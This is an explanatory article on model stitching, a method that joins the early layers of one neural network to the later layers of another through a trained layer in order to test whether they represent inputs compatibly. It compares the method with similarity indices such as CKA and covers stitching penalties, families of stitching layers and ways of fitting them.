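# Model stitching as a test of whether neural networks represent the same things

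## Comparing what two networks represent

Model stitching compares the internal representations of two trained neural networks. An experimenter connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then measures how well the joined network performs a task. If it performs about as well as the network that supplied the later layers, that is some evidence that the two networks encode their inputs in compatible ways. Researchers first used the method in computer vision and have since applied it to language models.

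### Layers, neurons and their order

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are called activations, and each position in a list is called a neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network of $L$ layers as the composition $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. The network's representation of an input at layer $l$ is the list of activations that layer outputs. Running $N$ inputs through the network and stacking the resulting lists gives a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. In image networks, a layer's activations usually form a three-dimensional array instead, with dimensions for height, width and channels. Each channel is the output of one filter that the network sweeps across the picture.

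Two networks can't be compared by matching their matrices column by column, because the order of the columns is arbitrary. Training starts from random weights, and nothing ties a given feature to a given position. Neuron 17 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, where the fur detector is neuron 203.

For example, suppose network A has a layer of three neurons, and a photograph of a cat produces the activations (3, 0, 1). The output layer multiplies these by the weights (2, −1, −4) and adds the products, which gives 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Network B is the same network with these neurons reordered so that A's third comes first, then A's first, then A's second. The photograph therefore produces the activations (1, 3, 0) in B, B's output weights are (−4, 2, −1), and the total is again 2. The two networks give the same output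 for every input. But feeding A's activations directly into B's output layer gives −12 + 0 − 1 = −13, so the joined network classifies the cat as a dog.

All the information was there, in the wrong places. A permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, repairs the damage:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
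=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The same matrix works for every other input, since it depends only on the order of the neurons. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector, so multiplying by this matrix is a very restricted case of one.

Real networks differ by more than the order of their neurons. One network may compute in a single neuron what another spreads over several. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work which found that permutation matrices alone cannot match two trained networks. Researchers must therefore decide which differences to ignore before calling two representations "the same".

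### Structural similarity indices

Some methods compare the two matrices of activations directly and return a single number, a structural similarity index. They use only the activations, not the rest of the network or the task.

The designers of these indices have disagreed about which differences between representations an index should ignore. One proposal was to ignore every invertible linear map, because multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, so the change seems to make no difference to how the network works. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) objected to this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, such an index gives the same score to all representations of full rank, however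 different they are. They also pointed out that training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions in the activations, and that networks trained from different random starts tend to share their largest directions. An index that ignores these differences in scale misses that agreement. Kornblith and colleagues preferred to ignore only rotations and reflections (which together include reorderings of neurons) and a uniform rescaling of all activations.

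The index that they proposed on this basis is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. In its linear form,

$$
\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}
$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator takes every pair of neurons, one from each network, and adds up the squares of their dot products across the inputs. The same quantity has a second reading. One can tabulate, for each network separately, how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs, and then ask how well the two tables agree; the algebra gives an identical result. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is exactly 1 for the two three-neuron networks above. The survey *Representation Potentials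 of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts CKA among the most widely used measures.

Two other indices recur in this literature. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted combination of neurons in each network so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and summarises the correlations. Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures the gap that remains between two sets of activations after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible.

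Kornblith and colleagues compared similarity indices using a test with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they used each index to find the most similar layer in another copy. The correct match was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified it 99.3% of the time, while the variants of canonical correlation did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. The gap was much smaller on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where every index did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA ranks layers sensibly, but it doesn't establish what any particular score means.

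In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) criticized centered kernel alignment (CKA) because the difference between a score of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to interpret. An engineer can't tell from either score what would happen if one representation replaced the other.

Their second complaint is that useless features affect CKA. Appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA between the old version and the new one, even though everything useful is still there and a later layer could give the noise a weight of zero. If the original has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and the noise coordinates have that same variance, CKA drops from 1 to $10/\sqrt{1100}$, or about 0.30. CKA can also miss changes that matter. Shuffling the positions of the pixels in an image representation, in the same way for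 every image, leaves CKA unchanged because a shuffle is an orthogonal map, but it destroys the spatial layout that a convolutional network relies on. And since CKA is symmetric, it can show that two representations differ but not that one is better.

### The question of use

Csiszárik and colleagues put the alternative in one sentence: "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" They call similarity in this sense functional, in contrast to similarity computed from the activations alone. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Klabunde and colleagues use "functional similarity" for a comparison of two networks' final outputs, which involves no exchange of parts.)

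The sender is the network whose early layers supply the representation, and the receiver is the network whose later layers take over. The stitching layer sits between them and does what the permutation matrix did in the example, except that the experimenter must train it, keeping the sender and receiver frozen. These three parts, run in sequence, form the stitched network. Its score is in meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy lost. However, the result holds only for the task tested, and each comparison requires a round of training, while CKA needs only some matrix products. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks.

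### Lenc and Vedaldi's joined networks

The first experiments of this kind appeared in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014; published as a conference paper in 2015), which mainly studied how a representation changes when the image is flipped, rotated or rescaled. Lenc and Vedaldi called a representation equivariant if a simple map on the activations can reproduce the effect of such a change. They applied the same idea to two networks, calling representations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ equivalent if there is a map $E$ such that $\phi'(x) \approx E\,\phi(x)$ for all images $x$.

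Taken literally, the definition is easy to satisfy. If $\phi$ loses no information about the image, some map $E$ always exists, since one can in principle recover the image from $\phi$ and run the second network on it. Lenc and Vedaldi recognized this and concluded that the structure of $E$ matters as well as its existence. For $E$ they used a bank of linear filters, which can form only weighted sums of the incoming channels.

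The receiver was AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The three senders had similar designs. One was also trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a collection of pictures of scenes, and one on a mixture of the two. For each convolutional layer, Lenc and Vedaldi cut both networks at that depth, joined the sender's first part to AlexNet's second part, and trained the filters between them so that the joined network would classify ImageNet pictures correctly. AlexNet alone ranks the right category first for 57% of the validation pictures. The joined networks, which they named "Franken-CNNs", reached the following accuracies (100 minus the error rates in the paper).

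| Join after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Layer 2 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| Layer 3 | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 54% | 51% | 46% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 48% | 35% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi left out the trained filters and passed the activations across unchanged, accuracy fell below 1%, the same failure as in the three-neuron example. With the filters in place, the first layer is interchangeable whatever data the sending network was trained on, and the second nearly so. In later layers, accuracy depends more on the training data. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers hold a generic code for images and later ones specialise in their task. The Places column fits that interpretation well. Still, its 35% accuracy at the fifth layer is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories,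 so even that layer of a network trained on scenes carries a good deal of information that AlexNet's remaining layers can use.

The extended journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), has the same title and appeared in print in 2019. It distinguishes coverage from equivalence, which the earlier paper had treated as one relation. A representation *covers* another if a simple map leads from the first to the second, so that the first contains at least as much information in accessible form. Two representations are *equivalent* only if each covers the other. Lenc and Vedaldi needed this distinction when they stitched a network to itself at different depths. Sending activations from a deep layer back into an earlier point mostly preserved the network's accuracy, whereas sending early activations forward past the layers in between could reduce it substantially.

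Direction mattered even more between architectures. The journal version adds VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are deeper and more accurate than AlexNet. The later layers of AlexNet reached 65.1% accuracy when they took the output of VGG-16's last convolutional block as input, compared with 57.5% for AlexNet intact. VGG-16's features were plainly not a copy of AlexNet's, since they improved its accuracy. The result is therefore evidence that they cover AlexNet's features, but weak evidence that the two represent the same things. In the opposite direction, AlexNet's features nearly always reduced VGG-16's accuracy somewhat. VGG-16's features failed in ResNet-50, where the error stayed above 90% at every join.

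That last failure is hard to interpret. Lenc and Vedaldi guessed that the cause was ResNet-50's residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output and which VGG-16 lacks. The stitching layer could equally be at fault. Where the two networks worked at different image resolutions, the stitch also had to resize the array of activations, and Lenc and Vedaldi found that matching resolution predicted success better than matching depth did. A failed stitch shows that the training procedure found no map within the permitted family, which cannot by itself prove that the sender lacks the information.

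### Snowflakes or Anna Karenina

Lenc and Vedaldi presented stitching as one analytical tool among several. Bansal and colleagues later used it to study a larger question, whether successful networks learn the same representations, and described two deliberately extreme answers. In the "snowflakes" picture, every trained network is different inside. Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy may still have incompatible internals because they started from different random weights, and a change of architecture or training objective would make them differ more. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after the Tolstoy novel that opens by saying all happy families are alike, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representations. Image networks, for instance, would all come to contain curve detectors, and better networks would contain better ones.

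Structural indices had given conflicting results, depending on which differences they were designed to ignore. Kornblith and colleagues report that earlier studies, which used canonical correlation or matched small groups of neurons, found little similarity between the middle layers of networks trained from different initializations. This favours the "snowflakes" view that such networks learn different representations. With their own index, however, they found that the layers lined up almost perfectly.

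Stitching can test two predictions of the Anna Karenina picture. If good networks are alike inside, replacing one network's early layers with another's should lower accuracy only slightly. If better networks hold better versions of the same representations, a strong sender should raise the accuracy of a weak receiver, an effect no symmetric index could detect. The journal experiments had already found such an improvement with VGG-16 and AlexNet, and an apparent counterexample to the first prediction with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues, and independently Csiszárik and colleagues, applied the test to newer image networks, mostly in pairs of the same architecture. The results for those pairs largely supported the Anna Karenina picture.

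## How a stitched network is built and scored

An experimenter first chooses a sender, a receiver and the layer at which to cut each one. Most studies use two networks of the same architecture and cut both at the same depth, but the method doesn't require this. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) compared layers of different shapes from different architectures. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) also stitched networks to themselves. For example, sending the output of a network's second block to its seventh skips the four blocks between them. Sending the output of the sixth block back to the fourth runs three blocks twice.

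The experimenter then freezes both networks and trains the stitching layer between the two cuts, usually to minimise the stitched network's loss on the task. Each training image passes through the whole stitched network, and gradient descent adjusts only the stitching layer. Finally, the experimenter measures performance on test images that were not used to train the stitching layer.

Every pair of layers needs its own stitching layer, so the computation adds up quickly. Balogh and Jelasity computed 22,880 stitching layers for one small table. Klabunde and colleagues add that training them involves randomness, which makes the final score less stable.

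### The stitching penalty

Bansal and colleagues give the formal definition. Let $g$ be the receiver, $g_{>k}$ its layers after layer $k$, and $r$ the function that the sender's early layers compute. Let $S$ be the family of permitted stitching layers and $L$ the loss on the task, such as the error rate on test images. The loss after stitching is then

$$
L_{\text{stitched}}=\inf_{s\in S}\,L\bigl(g_{>k}\circ s\circ r\bigr)
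$$

where $\circ$ feeds the output of the function on its right into the function on its left, and $\inf$ stands for the smallest value that the loss can approach as $s$ ranges over the family. The stitching penalty is $L_{\text{stitched}}-L(g)$, the loss after stitching minus the loss of the intact receiver. If the receiver alone misclassifies 5% of the images and the stitched network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

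A penalty of zero or less means that this receiver performs the task at least as well with the sender's representation as with the one from its own early layers. Bansal and colleagues mistakenly write "non-negative" for this condition. By their own formula, a positive penalty is a loss of performance, and in their appendix they treat a negative penalty as a sign of compatibility.

In experiments, gradient descent finds one stitching layer, whose loss may be higher than the infimum but cannot be lower. Apart from sampling noise in the test set, the measured penalty is therefore an upper bound on the true penalty, so a failed stitch is weaker evidence than a successful one.

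Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, connect the penalty to information theory. They measure the usable information in a representation by how much it lowers the cross-entropy of the best predictor in a given family. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct class.) They prove that a positive penalty, measured in cross-entropy, equals the usable information about the correct class that the receiver's representation adds to the sender's. The predictors here are the receiver's later layers, with or without a permitted stitching layer in front. When the penalty is negative, this added information is zero, so it doesn't distinguish a sender that does better than the receiver from one that does equally well.

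Instead of the penalty, Csiszárik and colleagues often report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. When VGG-16's features raised AlexNet's accuracy from 57.5% to 65.1%, for instance, the penalty was −7.6 points and the relative accuracy was 1.13. Relative accuracy doesn't fall to zero when a stitch fails completely. On a task with ten equally common classes and a receiver that is 95% accurate, a stitched network that guesses at random has a relative accuracy of about 0.11.

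Researchers have not settled on a threshold for success. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, require the stitched network to be at least as accurate as the receiver, while Almudévar and Ortega treat any ratio above 0.95 as high.

Both scores count correct answers without regard to which inputs the network got right. Two networks that are each 90% accurate may agree on only 80% of the inputs if they make mistakes on different ones. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) therefore measures how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agree with the receiver's on each input.

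### The form of the stitching layer

In convolutional networks, the stitching layer is normally a 1×1 convolution. At every position in the grid, it multiplies the sender's channel values by the same matrix to get the receiver's. If both networks have 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, the matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. A matrix connecting every sender activation to every receiver activation would need 65,536², or about 4.3 billion.

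Bansal and colleagues put a batch normalization step before and after the convolution. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, all the shifts and scales are fixed, so the three steps still amount to one affine map at each position. The extra steps make the layer easier to train without expanding the set of functions it can compute.

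They required the stitching layer to keep the stitched network within the receiver's architecture. A 1×1 convolution does this because it can be merged with a neighbouring convolution, leaving a network in which all but one layer comes unchanged from the sender or the receiver. They also tried 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 filters between two ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starts, and found that filter size had little effect on test error, so 1×1 was the natural choice.

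A transformer's activations consist of one vector per token, where a token is a piece of text or, in a vision transformer, a small patch of the image. The stitching layer multiplies every token's vector by the same matrix. Bansal and colleagues used vision transformers with vectors of 768 numbers, so the matrix had 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, about a twelfth as many as a standard transformer block of that width. The layer is therefore small compared with the networks it joins, but that many weights still give it considerably more freedom than the word "simple" suggests.

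Two image networks may also differ in the height and width of their arrays. Balogh and Jelasity resize each of the sender's channels to the receiver's dimensions before applying the 1×1 convolution. They use bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. Reducing the resolution loses spatial detail, which the stitching layer can't restore.

### What each family treats as the same

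The choice of family settles which differences between representations count. Suppose the family contains all orthogonal matrices, that is, all rotations and reflections, and someone rotates the sender's activations by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. For every stitching layer $s$ in the family, $sQ^{-1}$ is also in the family, and

$$
(sQ^{-1})(Q\,r(x)) = s\,r(x)
$$

The same stitched networks are still available, so the smallest loss is unchanged. By the same argument, reordering the neurons does not change the smallest loss for a family of permutations, and no invertible linear change affects it for the affine family. The table gives the number of adjustable parameters in each family for vectors of 768 numbers.

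| Family | Adjustable parameters | Differences that it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | None, only a choice of order | Order of the neurons |
| Rotations and reflections | 294,528 | Also mixing of neurons that preserves lengths and angles |
| Rotations and reflections with one overall scale | 294,529 | Also overall size |
| All affine maps | 590,592 | Also stretching, skewing, shifts and superfluous coordinates |

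Each family in the table contains the one above it, so moving down a row can lower the smallest possible loss but never raise it. Almudévar and Ortega measured this effect on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks, using three of these families to reconstruct each layer's activations from the other's. For every pair, affine maps explained the most variance, followed by rotations with scaling and then pure rotations. This order follows from the nesting, but the experiment shows that the choice of family matters in practice, because representations that look distant under rotations alone may look nearly identical under affine maps.

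A structural index involves a similar choice, though a less visible one. In the same study's fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotations with scaling ($R^2$ = 0.937, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). A CKA score is thus close to a measure of how well a rotation and a change of scale would align the two layers.

Affine stitching shares the property that Kornblith and colleagues criticized in some similarity indices, but their objection is weaker here. Their proof covers layers with at least as many neurons as input examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than the few hundred channels in a typical layer. A map that only memorized the training images would also do badly on the test images.

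The 1×1 convolution is at the same time stricter than CKA in one respect, which Bansal and colleagues illustrate with shuffled pixels. Suppose a representation has a single channel on a 2×2 grid, and a shuffle moves its values as follows:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}
\longrightarrow
\begin{pmatrix} d & a \\ b & c \end{pmatrix}
$$

A 1×1 convolution can multiply all four values by some weight and add a constant, but it can't move $a$ back to the top left. The receiver's later filters detect patterns among neighbouring positions, so they get scrambled input and the penalty should rise. CKA stays the same. Because of this mismatch, Almudévar and Ortega left convolutional networks out of their comparison with CKA.

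A family must also be small enough that the stitching layer can't solve the task by itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues say the layer has to allow non-trivial mappings without giving the stitched network more capacity than the two partial networks have together. Most researchers consider affine maps a suitable compromise.

A stitching layer with more capacity doesn't always score better. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stitching layers between two large vision transformers, DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text. The stitched network joined DINOv2's early layers to SigLIP2's later ones at layer 22 of 24 and classified satellite pictures. A linear stitching layer reached 69.6% accuracy, and a small two-layer network reached 71.8%. The most expressive option reached only 67.3%. It was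 a whole transformer block from DINOv2, with small trainable additions to its weights, that let tokens exchange information.

### Relevance to the task and direction

One advantage Bansal and colleagues claim for stitching over structural indices is that only the directions the receiver uses for the task affect the score. If the receiver's next layer gives a coordinate zero weight, the stitching layer can put anything there without raising the loss. The stitching layer can also discard useless coordinates of the sender, such as added noise, which lowers CKA. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, many pairs of layers had high relative accuracy even though neither layer could reconstruct the other well.

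Because of this selectivity, the result depends on the chosen task. Almudévar and Ortega tested the effect on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They kept the same trained representations and changed only the task, from predicting the exact class to predicting the group. Similarity was consistently higher for the group task, with rare exceptions that they attributed to training noise. Two networks may therefore both preserve whether a picture shows a flower but keep different details about the species. They would count as compatible in a test with a few broad classes but might not in a finer one.

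The second advantage is that the units are easy to interpret. A penalty of 3% on CIFAR-10 means that replacing the receiver's early layers lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points.

Stitching also depends on direction, the point of Lenc and Vedaldi's distinction between coverage and equivalence. Between two successive layers of one network, a map forward certainly exists, because the layer between them computes it (although that map may fall outside the affine family). A map back may not exist, since the layer may have discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch two networks $f$ and $g$ in both directions and take the lower of the two relative accuracies:

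$$
\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f\to g)}{\mathrm{acc}(g)},\;\frac{\mathrm{acc}(g\to f)}{\mathrm{acc}(f)}\right)
$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(f\to g)$ is the accuracy with $f$ as sender and $g$ as receiver. The most common difference between the two ratios in their data was about zero, probably because neighbouring layers are so alike, but many pairs differed widely.

Bansal and colleagues also use the asymmetry to judge which representation is better, reasoning that a sender that improves a receiver has the better one. Smith and colleagues found a case where this would make each representation better than the other. They trained one network to classify images by the shape of a digit and another by the colour of the background, then stitched them on images where shape and colour always indicate the same class. The stitched network was more accurate than the intact shape network when the colour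 network was the sender, and at some layers it was more accurate than the intact colour network when the roles were swapped. Adding a stitching layer to the shape network alone also raised its accuracy, so some of the improvement must come from the added layer.

### Between plugging in and retraining

Bansal and colleagues present stitching as a compromise between passing activations across the join unchanged and retraining everything after it. Csiszárik and colleagues measured how badly networks perform when the activations are unchanged, using pairs trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the cross-entropy between the combined network's outputs and the receiver's normal outputs, averaged over all layers. It was 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a ResNet-20. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The combined networks scored worse than this because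 they put high confidence in the wrong classes.

At the opposite extreme, full fine-tuning retrains all the receiver's later layers on the sender's activations, so those layers can learn to perform well whatever the sender supplies. Bansal and colleagues froze the random early layers of an untrained ResNet-164 and trained the layers above them from scratch. The result could overstate how similar the random network was to a trained one. Stitching an untrained ResNet-18 into a trained one produced a high penalty at later layers but a low one at the earliest, where random filters apparently work almost as well as learned ones. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also recommends using a randomly initialized sender as a control, to gauge how much unwanted learning the stitching layer does.

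Another common test, the linear probe, trains a linear classifier directly on a layer's activations, without a second network. Early layers score poorly because straight boundaries can't yet separate the classes in their activations. An early layer of an excellent network will usually score below a late layer of a mediocre one, so the probe mostly measures depth. In a stitched network, the receiver's nonlinear layers come after the join and can use early features that no linear classifier could. A probe also doesn't measure compatibility, because it tests whether the class can be predicted from the activations, not whether another network could use them.

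### The choice of baseline

A penalty or a relative accuracy depends on the score used for the intact receiver. The choice of score is obvious when both networks learned the same task from similar data, as in most of Bansal and colleagues' experiments. But if the networks learned from different data, the experimenter has to decide whether to test the receiver on its own data or on the sender's.

Smith and colleagues faced this choice with Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer reveals the class, so a network must rely on shape. They joined a sender trained on the stylized pictures to a receiver trained on the ordinary ones, and fitted and tested the stitching layer on stylized pictures. The stitched network did best when joined just before the final classifier, with a top-5 accuracy of 72.30%, meaning that the correct class was among its five highest-ranked guesses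 for 72.30% of the pictures. The figures this result can be compared with differ widely.

| Baseline | Top-5 accuracy | Stitched network at 72.30% |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver on ordinary pictures | 92.86% | 20.6 points below |
| Sender on stylized pictures | 78.96% | 6.7 points below |
| Receiver on stylized pictures | 16.4% | 55.9 points above |

The stitched network succeeds at every layer Smith and colleagues tried if it is compared with the receiver on stylized pictures, since even the worst join reached 22.65%, but it fails at every layer if it is compared with the receiver on its own task. They chose the stricter baseline and reported that the two networks were incompatible. Neither baseline is quite fair. The lenient one only requires the stitched network to beat a receiver that had never learned to handle stylized pictures, while the strict one requires 92.86% on pictures where the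 sender, using all of its layers, reaches only 78.96%. The sender's accuracy suggests that much of the shortfall comes from a difficult task or a weak sender, not from the join.

Mai and colleagues add a baseline that controls for what the stitching layer itself learns. They insert an identical stitching layer into the receiver alone, at the same position, and train it on the same data with the same loss. On the satellite pictures, a linear classifier on the output of intact DINOv2 was 46.7% accurate. Sending SigLIP2's activations into DINOv2 at layer 22 raised accuracy to 72.2%, an apparent gain of 25.5 points. Neither network had been built for satellite pictures, however, and the stitching layer could adapt to them during training. DINOv2 stitched to itself reached 69.9%, which leaves 2.3 points to attribute to SigLIP2. When the sender was CLIP, an older model that did worse on these pictures,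 the stitched network was more accurate than CLIP but less accurate than the self-stitched receiver.

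## Ways of fitting the stitching layer

The family of permitted maps limits what a stitching layer can do, but the experimenter still has to pick one map from it, and the method used can change the score a great deal. In task loss matching, the experimenter picks the map that gives the best final output. In direct matching, the experimenter picks the map whose output is closest to the activations that the receiver's early layers would have supplied.

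### Matching the output

Write $h(x)=g_{>k}(s(r(x)))$ for the stitched network's output on an input $x$, in the same notation as for the stitching penalty. With true labels $y$, task loss matching solves

$$
\min_{s\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\,y)\bigr]
$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training examples. This objective rewards a high probability for the correct class and nothing else. Any activations at the join that lead to the right answer are as good as any others.

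The other version replaces each label with the class probabilities that the intact receiver assigns to the same input, known as soft labels:

$$
\min_{s\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\,g(x))\bigr],\qquad
\mathrm{CE}(q,p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln q_c
$$

Suppose the receiver, given a picture of a cat, assigns a probability of 0.4 to "cat" and 0.6 to "dog". Training with the true label pushes the stitched network towards a probability of 1 for "cat". Training with the soft label pushes it towards the receiver's 0.4 and 0.6, so the loss is lower if it repeats the receiver's mistake than if it corrects it. Soft labels therefore train the stitched network to imitate the receiver, and they don't require anyone to label the pictures.

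Csiszárik and colleagues used soft labels for their main experiments. They also tried true labels and found the results so highly correlated that the choice did not affect their main observations. Athanasiadis and colleagues, however, found that the two versions can behave differently, especially in the stricter test they designed, and they report them separately.

### Matching the activations

For direct matching, the experimenter runs the same $n$ inputs through both networks and records the activations at the two cuts. Let $A$ hold the sender's activations and $B$ the receiver's, with one row per input. The task is then to find a matrix $M$ in the permitted family $\mathcal{C}$ that solves

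$$
\min_{M\in\mathcal{C}}\;\lVert AM-B\rVert_F
$$

This formula uses neither the labels nor the receiver's later layers. In a convolutional network, each grid position supplies a separate row, so even 100 pictures on a 32×32 grid give 102,400 rows. Balogh and Jelasity fitted their maps on 100 pictures, and Athanasiadis and colleagues on 500.

Csiszárik and colleagues list three families for which the best $M$ has an exact formula, with no need for gradient descent. If any matrix is allowed, the answer is the least-squares solution

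$$
M_{\mathrm{LS}}=A^{\dagger}B
$$

where $A^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of $A$. When the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, it equals $(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$. Adding a column of ones to $A$ turns the linear map into an affine one.

The other two formulas use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as $USV^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each pair of directions a strength, in descending order. If only rotations and reflections are allowed, one decomposes $A^{\top}B=USV^{\top}$, and the best map is

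$$
M=UV^{\top}
$$

Without $S$, the map can rotate the sender's activations but not stretch them. This map solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which underlies the Procrustes distance.

If the map may have a rank of at most $k$, so that it passes on only $k$ independent directions, one first computes the unrestricted predictions and decomposes them as $AM_{\mathrm{LS}}=USV^{\top}$. The best map is

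$$
M=M_{\mathrm{LS}}V_kV_k^{\top}
$$

where $V_k$ holds the first $k$ columns of $V$. It keeps the $k$ strongest directions of the predictions and discards the rest. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression.

Unrestricted least squares fits each of the receiver's coordinates separately, so a coordinate with a large variance doesn't affect how well the others are fitted. If the stitching layer's rank is limited, the coordinates must share a smaller number of dimensions, and direct matching then gives priority to those with large variance, whether or not the receiver uses them.

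### A rank-one example

Suppose the sender and the receiver have identical representations with two coordinates. The first is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and half the pictures show cats. The second is +10 or −10 at random, independently of the animal. Their variances are 1 and 100. The receiver's next layer uses only the first coordinate.

Without a limit on the rank, the identity map satisfies both objectives perfectly. A rank-one map can keep only one of the two coordinates intact:

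| Map | Mean squared error at the join | Share of variance reproduced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps coordinate 2 | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| Keeps coordinate 1 | 100 | 1% | 100% |

Direct matching selects the map that keeps coordinate 2, since that leaves the smallest error. The receiver then gets a zero in the only coordinate it uses, so it gives the same answer for every picture and is right half the time. Task loss matching selects the map that keeps coordinate 1. That map's output barely resembles the receiver's normal activations, yet the stitched network makes no mistakes.

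Csiszárik and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real networks. They stitched pairs of Tiny-10, a simple ten-layer network for CIFAR-10 whose layers have 16, 32 or 64 channels, and limited the stitching layer to rank $k = 4$, 8 or 16. For task loss matching, they made the layer a bottleneck, with one matrix that reduces the channels to $k$ numbers and another that expands them again. For direct matching, they used the reduced-rank formula. At the same rank, task loss matching gave more accurate stitched networks than direct matching, and the results for ResNet-20 were similar.

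They concluded that the size of a principal component (one of the uncorrelated directions that together account for the variance in a set of activations) does not track how much useful information it carries. Task loss matching has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it trains on the same quantity used to score the two methods. But direct matching did fairly well on nearly every layer of Tiny-10 when the rank was unlimited, so that advantage alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The result also counts against similarity indices that discard small principal components before comparing two networks, as one variant of canonical correlation analysis does.

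### Direct and task loss matching compared

Csiszárik and colleagues did not limit the rank in their main comparison. They stitched pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and a different order of training pictures, and averaged the results over ten runs. Tiny-10 and ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The third architecture, Inception V1, predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of the faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

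With task loss matching, the stitched network came close to the receiver's accuracy at most joins in ResNet-20, and its accuracy never collapsed in Tiny-10. The worst results came after ResNet-20's first convolution, where relative accuracy was still 80%. Direct matching did significantly worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers. It still worked fairly well in the middle of ResNet-20 and almost everywhere in Tiny-10, even though it ignores what the receiver does with the activations.

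For Inception V1, they also published the relative accuracy at each join, for two networks trained on CelebA and for a sender trained on ImageNet. Four of the nine joins are below, from early to late.

| Join after | CelebA sender, direct | CelebA sender, task loss | ImageNet sender, direct | ImageNet sender, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 3a | 99.45% | 99.88% | 97.72% | 99.77% |
| Module 4a | 99.41% | 99.85% | 97.73% | 99.41% |
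| Module 4d | 98.80% | 99.91% | 93.45% | 98.42% |
| Module 5b | 99.92% | 100.08% | 95.57% | 97.02% |

These percentages make the differences look smaller than they are. Most of the 40 attributes are unevenly distributed, so a network that always gave the more common answer would reach a relative accuracy of 87.63%. Only the remaining 12.37 points reflect what the networks learned about individual faces. With the ImageNet sender at module 4d, direct matching preserved 5.8 of those points, or 47%, while task loss matching preserved 10.8, or 87%. With the CelebA sender, both methods preserved most of the 12.37 points.

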